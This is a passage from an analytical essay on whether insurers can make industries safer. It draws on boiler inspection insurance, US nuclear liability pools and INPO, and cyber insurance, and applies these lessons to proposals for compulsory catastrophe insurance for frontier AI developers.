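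The FAA's control over output gives safety staff a stronger argument. At Moody's old estimate, going from 47 to 52 aircraft a month would earn Boeing $60 million to $75 million a month, which would match the entire $455 million in six to eight months. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing has built a new 737 assembly line but must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from there. The head of production will want to hear from an inspector who finds a fault that could cause Boeing to fail that audit.

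## Boilers and nuclear plants: insurers that inspect

Regulators and prosecutors made Boeing spend more on its checks only after people had died. An insurer has a financial reason to act earlier, because it pays when a customer has an accident. But it can just collect premiums and spread the cost of accidents among its customers. Insurance may even cause more accidents, because insured customers have less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard.

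Suppose a mill owner's boiler has a 2 per cent chance of exploding each year. Once he has insurance, he puts off repairs, and the chance rises to 2.5 per cent. The insurer then sends an inspector, who makes him fix the worst faults, and the chance falls to 1.2 per cent. This cuts the risk by 1.3 percentage points, but 0.5 of those only cancel the moral hazard, so the net regulatory effect is 0.8 points. If a less thorough inspector had found some real faults but cut the chance only to 2.2 per cent, the mill would still have been more dangerous than it was before the owner bought insurance.

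### When insurers reduce harm

Trout collects cases in which insurers made their customers safer and others in which they failed to. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that would probably gain if governments made insurance against AI risks compulsory, though the company did not fund the paper.

Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more and refuse cover. They can also make customers pay the first part of any loss (the deductible) and reject a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. Some insurers also fund safety research. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and insurers lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. In one US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30 per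 cent safer.

An insurer uses these tools only if they save it more than they cost. A $50,000 inspection is cheap for one customer with $500 million of cover. Inspecting a thousand customers with $500,000 of cover each would cost $50 million, although the insurer has the same total at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

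Competition can discourage inspection too. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without spending anything. An insurer with no competitors avoids this problem. A mutual, which is owned by its customers, largely avoids it too, because the savings go back to them. A mutual's customers are often in the same trade, so they can also recognise each other's bad habits. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals.

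If a customer has to pay only when someone proves negligence, its insurer, like the customer itself, may find it cheaper to hire lawyers to fight claims than engineers to prevent accidents. Strict liability reduces this incentive because the customer has to pay whether or not it was careless. Insurers also do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, because the careless customer may no longer exist by then.

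The evidence from pollution insurance fits this account. Insurance seems to have made small, frequent pollution worse or helped only slightly, but it appears to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. In car insurance, where each policy is small, one study found strong evidence of moral hazard.

### Hartford's inspectors

Boiler insurers are the classic early example of insurers that inspect. In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. According to the company's history, most people treated such disasters as acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two now and then.

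The idea of regular inspection came from England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but paid nothing if one blew up. In 1859 an English company combined inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which says it opened on 30 June 1866, brought the combination to the United States.

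An early Hartford policy covering a small plant for $4,000 cost about $40 a year. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916) put inspection costs at about half of all premium income. At that ratio, about $20 of the $40 would have gone on inspection, and the rest had to cover claims, commissions and administration. The customer was therefore buying an inspection service at least as much as insurance. Fitch warned that an insurer that saved money on inspections risked a much larger increase in claims.

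Under this arrangement, the factory owner no longer controlled the inspection budget. Even in a bad year, when he could dismiss his own engineer to save money, he couldn't make Hartford inspect less often. He could still cancel the policy, because the insurance was voluntary.

Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077, or 12 per cent, were dangerous, according to figures Fitch reproduces from *The Locomotive*, Hartford's magazine. The defects included 7,958 faulty pressure gauges and 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Some of the boilers would probably have exploded without inspection, but nobody can say how many, because an owner might have noticed a bad gauge himself.

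Explosion rates would be better evidence, but the surviving figures are hard to compare. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed a Hartford report from 1869, when the company had 2,500 boilers in its care and only one had suffered slight damage that month. At that rate, about one boiler in 200 would have had an accident each year. The count from the 1850s isn't a rate per boiler, so it can't show whether uninsured boilers did worse. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance.

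Boiler laws make it even harder to isolate the insurers' effect. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced rules for building boilers two years later, and other states followed. Any fall in explosions after that could be due to the laws, the insurers or better steel. The insurers may also have influenced the laws, since HSB says its standards quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers.

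Locomotive boilers offer a rough comparison because most were uninsured. Fitch reports that their accident record was very bad until the federal Interstate Commerce Commission began to control how railways designed, built and inspected them. Explosions fell noticeably within a year or two. The period is short, but the drop suggests that inspection and construction rules could make boilers safer without an insurer.

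### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Nuclear power has the features that Trout thinks favour regulation by insurance. Serious accidents are rare and extremely expensive, and insurers have few customers, each of which needs a large policy.

In the 1950s US electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. It capped the companies' liability for an accident, made them buy insurance, and promised government money for losses above what the insurers would cover. Insurers pooled their resources in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that sells this liability cover. Congress later phased out most of the government's promise and, in 1975, made plant operators insure one another instead.

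The current sums come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of nuclear plants.

| Damage outside the plant | Who pays | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | ANI, out of premiums collected in advance | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | All operators, after the accident | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
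| Surcharge | All operators, if the second layer is too small | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first two layers come to $15.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the surcharge takes the total to a little over $16 billion. The first layer was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

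A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for the first layer in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of the cover. ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it can add a surcharge if they find weaknesses. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings broadly agree with the NRC's findings, so the surcharges seem to reflect real differences between plants.

In the second layer, all the operators share the cost of an accident. If one caused $5 billion of damage, ANI would pay $500 million and the operators would owe the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant, so every operator has a reason to want the others to be careful.

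But the second layer does little to reward a company for its own care. An operator that causes an accident owes the same $47 million per reactor as everyone else, and a plant with an excellent record gets no discount. The layer had existed for four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and in that time the operators did not set up a common inspectorate. Trout concludes that charging rivals only after a disaster may not be enough to make them police one another.

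### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The insurance worked well as compensation. The insurers had $140 million available and quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the operators never had to pay into the second layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

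ANI was already insuring nuclear operators against liability before the accident, so the insurance had failed as prevention, at least at this plant. Trout accepts that this supports the sceptics' view, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurance.

A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their shared reputation gave them a reason to police one another, but sometimes also a reason to discourage openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle.

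The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 to each of the 66 US nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more on its report.

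INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

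In most companies, a warning from safety staff has to get past several managers before it reaches the top, and Boeing's production warnings achieved little even when they got there. INPO gave its grades directly to the chief executive, in front of the people whose opinion he probably valued most.

The grades also affected what he paid for insurance. After Three Mile Island the NRC began requiring insurance for cleaning up the plant itself, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own, sells it. NEIL's staff read the grades at INPO's office at least once a year, and sites with good grades paid lower premiums. NEIL also has its own loss-prevention department and a panel of nuclear engineers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance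 Limited and Subsidiaries*.

INPO membership is formally voluntary, but an operator that left would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else. None had ever tried, and the National Commission expected NEIL's board to quickly consider dropping any operator that did. Without NEIL, the operator would have nowhere to buy the cleanup insurance that the NRC requires, so it would be very hard to run a nuclear plant outside INPO.

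The National Commission calls the lower premiums a "tremendous financial incentive" but doesn't say how large the discount was, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the premiums from that of the annual meeting. A chief executive might have worked just as hard to avoid a 4 if the only consequence had been embarrassment.

The companies INPO inspects fund it, paying according to how many sites and reactors they have. Its board, made up mostly of their chief executives, approves the budget. The budget rose from $81.6 million in 2007 to $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million per reactor, though this arrangement could have kept it low. No company can cut the inspection of its own plant without persuading the others to cut everyone's. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates often can't do.

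### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut. A panel INPO had assembled condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

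INPO had complained about the plant for years, but it was the NRC that closed it. People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power, whereas Trout uses the case to show that self-regulation needed a public authority behind it. The NRC also benefited from INPO, which had found the problems and could judge the recovery plan as a group of fellow operators.

### Performance before and after

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) compares the plants of that year with those of the early 1980s.

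| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of maximum possible output that a typical plant produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Staff's collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

These improvements are large, but INPO is reporting on its own members. The NRC's public assessments give some independent support. In the round covered by the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants*, no reactor fell into the three worst of the regulator's five categories.

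INPO's share of the credit is much less clear. Every US operator joined at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Measuring from the early 1980s may exaggerate the improvement, because plants were then sometimes out of service to make changes the NRC had ordered.

Operators also had a strong commercial reason to improve. A reactor costs almost as much to own idle as running. Raising the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor from 63 to 91 per cent of its maximum gives about 2.5 million extra megawatt-hours a year. At $40 each, these are worth nearly $100 million, about a hundred times what INPO costs per reactor. Many of the faults that endanger a reactor also interrupt its output, so the same repair often improves both profit and safety. In contrast, a bank that launders money or an AI company that releases a risky model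 can earn more for years by being careless.

Meltdowns are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to measure from year to year. A 1981 study cited by Trout calculated from ANI's premiums that insurers expected a serious accident once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000. Research published in 1992 found that the insurers had been closer to the truth, which is an argument for letting someone who will have to pay for an accident estimate the risk.

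Since Three Mile Island, however, US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. The insurers' old premiums implied about ten. Either the plants became far safer after 1981 or the premiums exaggerated the danger, which is possible because insurers charge extra when they are unsure. If the plants became safer, the reforms as a whole deserve a lot of credit, but the figures don't show how much belongs to each of INPO, the NRC and the insurers.

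### The ceiling on liability

Critics of Price-Anderson regard the cap on liability as a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the industry would pay about $16 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion unless Congress made the companies pay more. Operators would pay much higher premiums if they had to insure against the full damage, and some might not have built plants at all.

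Victims wouldn't necessarily be better off without the Act. The company that caused the accident might owe $100 billion, but it would run out of money long before it had paid that much, and the pool can raise more than most single operators could. However, the ceiling removes the industry's financial reason to prevent the part of the damage above $16 billion. Trout thinks this matters little if the ceiling is high enough, because companies probably wouldn't take much more care beyond a certain level of damage, though that judgement would be hard to test.

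An industry that copied the arrangement would need either a ceiling close to the damage from the worst accident it could plausibly cause, or strict public rules for damage above that ceiling. Anyone designing the compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout proposes for AI developers faces the same choice.

### Secret grades

INPO shares a plant's grade only with its members' chief executives and site managers, and with NEIL, so people who live near the plant can't find it out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

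Secrecy probably makes the inspections better. An engineer is more likely to admit a mistake to a colleague from another plant if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also shares lessons with other plants without naming the site. But outsiders have to trust that a friendly inspector will still give a plant a low grade when it deserves one.

In nuclear power they don't have to rely on that trust alone. The NRC carries out its own inspections and publishes its assessments. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Operators may also show the NRC their INPO reports.

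The National Commission gives two examples of what can happen without such a regulator. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme as a failure in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed. Electricity companies also persuaded the authorities to accept a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

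Embedded evaluators at AI companies face a similar trade-off, since they see more than they can publish. The nuclear example suggests giving the full findings to a public authority that can act on them, even if the public gets only a summary.

### Few owners with one reputation

INPO suits an industry with a small number of companies, fixed sites and similar machines. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. Oil drilling has many more companies, of very different sizes, and their rigs move and their methods change. The companies also didn't want competitors' engineers looking at their technology, and they worried that cooperation might break antitrust law.

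The commission still recommended a safety institute for oil, partly because nuclear operators hadn't been united either. Before Three Mile Island, each had behaved like "an island unto itself". The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Some in the industry told the commission that API's standards had sunk to a level almost every company could already meet. INPO avoids this conflict by not lobbying for nuclear power or publicising it.

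Few companies develop frontier AI, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. In that respect the industry is closer to nuclear power than to oil. But nuclear plants all sell the same electricity, so a utility loses little if another learns how it maintains its pumps. An AI company would lose more by sharing its methods, because they are a large part of what it has to sell. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, the main safety body of the leading AI developers, as a possible beginning, though still very far from comparable to INPO.

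The nuclear industry is becoming more varied. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO says a fair number of the companies planning new reactors, but not all, have joined its supplier programme. INPO has set up a committee to hear what these companies need and how it might adapt its methods.

Insurance will put less pressure on some of these newcomers. The $500 million policy and the shared second layer apply only to large reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations requires $2.5 million of liability cover for a reactor with a thermal output of between 1 and 10 megawatts. According to Trout's contacts, insurers start watching closely at around $100 million of cover. A bad accident at one of these small reactors could still damage the reputation of every large plant in the country.

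## Insurance for cyber attacks and for AI

The main argument against expecting insurers to make AI safer is the record of cyber insurers, which cover companies' losses from hacking and stolen data. Nuclear insurers sell a few enormous policies and send engineers to inspect the plants, while cyber insurers sell many smaller policies and compete hard for customers.

### Questionnaires instead of inspectors

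Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace cyber insurance back to a 2002 California law that made companies tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. They cite a 2015 study in which companies that had suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on finding and investigating it.

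The US Department of Homeland Security wanted the cyber insurance market to grow, and in October 2012 it brought experts together in Washington to discuss how. In theory, insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also change their terms every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

But insurers didn't have the data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but usually not other attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's.

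Insurers rarely examined customers' computers either. They sent long questionnaires, but a company could answer truthfully and still be easy to hack. For example, it might use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the checks light. An insurer that insisted on stricter checks could lose the customer to a competitor.

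Small premiums help explain this. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum payout, so $10 million of cover might cost between $5,000 and $50,000 a year. Hartford spent about half its premium income on inspecting boilers, but half of a cyber premium that size would pay for only a brief inspection of a large company's network.

Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. Two hospital groups of the same size would pay the same even if one had neglected its security for years. More accurate pricing might not have changed much, though. If a company pays $25,000 a year, a generous 20 per cent discount for better security saves it $5,000, which won't pay for another security engineer.

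Insurers also lost information because of the lawyers they often supply to oversee the investigation after an attack. These lawyers may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, in case the victims' lawyers obtain the record. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is far more hopeful about insurance but agrees that such lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the hacked company. This makes the company safer in court but prevents it from learning from the attack.

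### What changed after the ransomware losses

Ransomware locks a company's files until the company pays the attacker. According to *The Dark Side of Insurance*, attacks rose by 300 per cent in 2020, and the sums demanded rose by more than 170 per cent in a year. Insurers hadn't expected the surge in claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers have since become stricter. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. They also scan customers' systems continuously, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* likewise links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' nervousness about cyber risk.

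An insurer's requirement can do more for a security budget than a discount on the premium. A head of security who has asked for multi-factor authentication for years can now tell the finance director that the company will lose its cover without it. But the company can still install the control badly. Schwarcz and Wolff found in 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires and often lacked good evidence about which controls work best.

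Trout points to insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, as a sign that insurers can price cyber risk. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4 per cent. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its old level. Trout blames the rise on the COVID-19 pandemic, which insurers in general had not foreseen. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 as well as 2020.

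A low loss ratio also doesn't show that customers have become safer. If an insurer pays $60 in claims for every $100 of premiums and then doubles its prices, the ratio falls to 30 per cent, but its customers are as easy to hack as before. Comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones would provide better evidence.

Cyber insurers also worry about one failure hitting thousands of customers at once, because many companies depend on Windows or Amazon's cloud. Many policies exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. *Courting Disaster* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2021) found that insurers had kept their maximum payouts artificially low to protect themselves, but that competition was making it harder to keep them low.

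### Policies that don't mention AI

Companies that build or use AI already have insurance that may cover some of the harm. Trout lists three main kinds of policy.

| Policy | AI accident it might cover |
| --- | --- |
| Technology errors and omissions | An AI agent gives wrong information or puts a fault into a customer's software |
| Commercial general liability | An AI agent inside a physical product injures someone or damages property |
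| Cyber | An AI agent creates a security hole or makes a data breach worse, though few policies would pay for this |

Until recently, insurers dealt with AI losses mostly through cyber and errors-and-omissions policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers call the risk "silent AI". US courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

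The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published AI exclusions in July 2025. Insurers could add them to general liability policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work.

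The phrase "arising out of" could exclude many claims. If a builder used a chatbot to calculate the load on one beam, and the beam later fell on someone, the insurer could refuse the claim even though the builder did everything else by hand. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over such cases. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

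US insurers generally have to file new wording with each state. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records of generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO wording or their own equivalents.

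Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, draws a stronger conclusion than these records support. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it. An insurer could file in 49 states without adding the exclusion to any policy. A lawyer Jergler interviewed couldn't yet tell how broad each insurer's exclusions would be or which kinds of cover would contain them.

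An exclusion removes the moral hazard, because the customer has to pay for its own AI accidents, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to check the customer's AI. A hospital that notices the exclusion when it renews its policy might test its chatbot more often, but one that misses it will take no extra care and will have no cover.

### Specialist AI insurance

Several start-ups now compete to insure the risks that other policies exclude. Trout names four: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Testudo has backing from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and Ross (2026) reports that the start-up also helps customers find where their use of AI makes them most vulnerable. For years, a few insurers have sold a narrower product that pays out if an AI system performs worse than promised.

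As of August 2026, however, businesses could not buy replacement cover from an "admitted" insurer, one that a state has licensed to sell standard cover there. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when insurers excluded cyber risks from general liability policies.

AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, compares this approach to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. An audit before the sale is closer to Hartford's inspections than to a cyber insurer's questionnaire. An insurer also has more reason than an ordinary auditor to be thorough, because it pays if the audit misses something.

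But AIUC and its competitors need customers, and a start-up with a demanding audit may lose them to one with an easier audit, as happened in cyber insurance. Trout accepts that checks by outside companies could turn into box-ticking. Many of the people who check AI companies also know one another. For example, Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC founder, sat on METR's board when the article appeared and had previously run METR's operations.

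### What frontier developers have

Companies that build AI models remain hard to insure, even though start-ups will insure a hospital's chatbot. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, though Semafor notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had recently agreed to pay authors over pirated books, partly from its own money.

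Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that insurers couldn't afford a mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A bank, a retailer and a hospital may all rely on the same model, and one flaw in it could lead all three to claim in the same week.

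The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering whether to set aside investors' money to insure itself. OpenAI had also considered a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. The Stack reported in early 2026 that the captive was not yet in place.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it no longer needs insurance to pay a claim of the size it settled in 2025. Insurance can change how a company that rich behaves only through the checks the insurer carries out.

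### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout proposes that governments require the few frontier AI developers to each buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude harm from biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, as ordinary policies usually would. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and developers could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

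The cover is only for catastrophes because customers already punish small, frequent failures, and ordinary insurance pays for many of them. Trout expects a broader law, which also covered hospitals and retailers for everyday mistakes, to turn out as cyber insurance did, with many insurers competing to sell small policies, waiting to see what claims came in, and checking very little.

Developers couldn't easily buy the proposed policy today. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a high price. The market would probably fail above $500 million.

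| Type of cover | Yearly premium, as a share of the maximum payout | Cost of $300 million of cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $150,000–$1.5 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $0.9 million–$9 million |
| AI catastrophes (insurers' guess) | 6–10% | $18 million–$30 million |

At an annual premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about as much as Anthropic expects to spend each year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford the premiums. The cover required of smaller developers could depend on how much AI work they do.

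Trout sees an advantage in the lack of supply, because it would force the industry to create a specialist insurer. The developers could form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they refused, the government could order insurance companies to share the risk in a pool, which would probably charge more. According to Trout, US law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from those on boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a rival developer.

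The $100 million safety project described earlier shows why it matters that there is only one insurer. The project cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, and the developer would be liable for a tenth of the damage. Without insurance, the project saves the developer an expected $50 million. With $2 billion of cover, the insurer gets $20 million of that saving and the developer keeps $30 million, so insurance shifts part of the incentive to the insurer without increasing the total.

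An insurer that covers several developers can recover some of the benefit that would otherwise spill over to rivals. If five developers each have a $2 billion policy with a different insurer, each insurer saves $20 million and none will pay for the project. If one insurer covers all five and the method works for all of them, that insurer saves $100 million and only breaks even. With $5 billion policies, enough to cover each developer's whole liability, it would save $250 million.

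A mutual with five members would also be fragile. If each member paid $200 million a year, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year, and one maximum claim would use up two years' premiums. If all five models had the same flaw, the claims could reach $10 billion. The mutual would need a lot of capital from its members, or help from other insurers, before it could promise to pay.

Trout bars captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because any claim Google's captive paid would be paid with Google's own money. A captive also shares its parent's interests, including winning the race for the market, and would do nothing for the industry's shared reputation. Captives also make insurance harder for other developers to get. If the richest developers insured themselves, a mutual would be left with the start-ups, which couldn't raise as much money together.

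The proposal also depends on who must pay for accidents. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, and a company that would owe nothing for a disaster has little to insure. Trout wants developers to pay for these catastrophes whether or not they were careless. If victims had to prove negligence, courts would compare the developer with the rest of the industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low.

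Trout cites workplace accidents as a case where clear liability worked well. In the 1910s, US law made employers responsible for injuries to their workers, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines also became safer in those years, so the insurers' work doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### The $20 billion limit

Trout used the largest policies sold so far to estimate that one company can insure $20 billion. Policies for airlines and nuclear operators pay a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, and it also has to cover claims from hurricanes, fires and car crashes. One $20 billion claim would take almost 2 per cent of it.

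Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* and papers by the law professor Gabriel Weil treated developers' inability to pay damages (judgment-proofness) as the main problem. Trout now disagrees, partly because most of the leading developers could pay $20 billion. Anthropic's ability to pay that much was doubtful in 2025, but it now has more than six times that amount.

The other reason is that Trout doubts putting more assets at risk would change the companies' behaviour much. Trout doesn't expect that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is a guess about two particular people, but it fits the evidence that competition and overconfidence also push companies to take too little care. An insurer could counteract both only if it wasn't competing itself and had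 a large sum at stake.

In Noema, Weil imagines a larger disaster, in which an AI system kills a million people. Under its 2025 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing paid the families of its crash victims about $1.3 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would cost $1.3 trillion, which is ten times what Anthropic has on hand and more than the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers. Weil argues that a company has no financial reason to care about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance.

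Trout's $20 billion test leaves out disasters of that size. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would have to award them after smaller accidents that showed a company had risked a much larger one, because after the larger one there would be too little left to collect. They would then have to judge how close the smaller accident had come to being a catastrophe. Alternatively, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium for disasters too big for private insurers and spend the money on safety.

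Weil and Trout also differ over who should pay first. If a start-up with $4 billion in assets caused $10 billion of damage, an ordinary policy with high enough limits would cover nearly all of it and the start-up would keep its assets, which creates moral hazard. Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after the company has lost everything, so the start-up would pay $4 billion and the insurer $6 billion. Trout isn't sure this is better, because a company already close to failure may take more risks to survive.

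### Can anyone price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same faults as cyber insurance, and in some ways worse ones. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and a victim may never learn that a hacker used AI. Few insurers employ people who can examine a frontier model. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work, so an insurer might demand the wrong ones. They make an exception for harms such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and common enough for insurers to collect data on.

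Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history, and that AI is easier to test than a nuclear plant because experts can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails. Such testing should help with everyday failures, such as a chatbot that reveals private records. It helps less with catastrophes, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests of biological knowledge showed.

Insurers could also require safeguards without knowing exactly what each one is worth, as cyber insurers now do. Even a crude premium, such as one based only on how widely a company used its models, might slow the race by making it more expensive to expand faster. Trout concedes that this premium would not reward a company for being careful, but thinks AI companies probably expand too fast as well as taking too little care.

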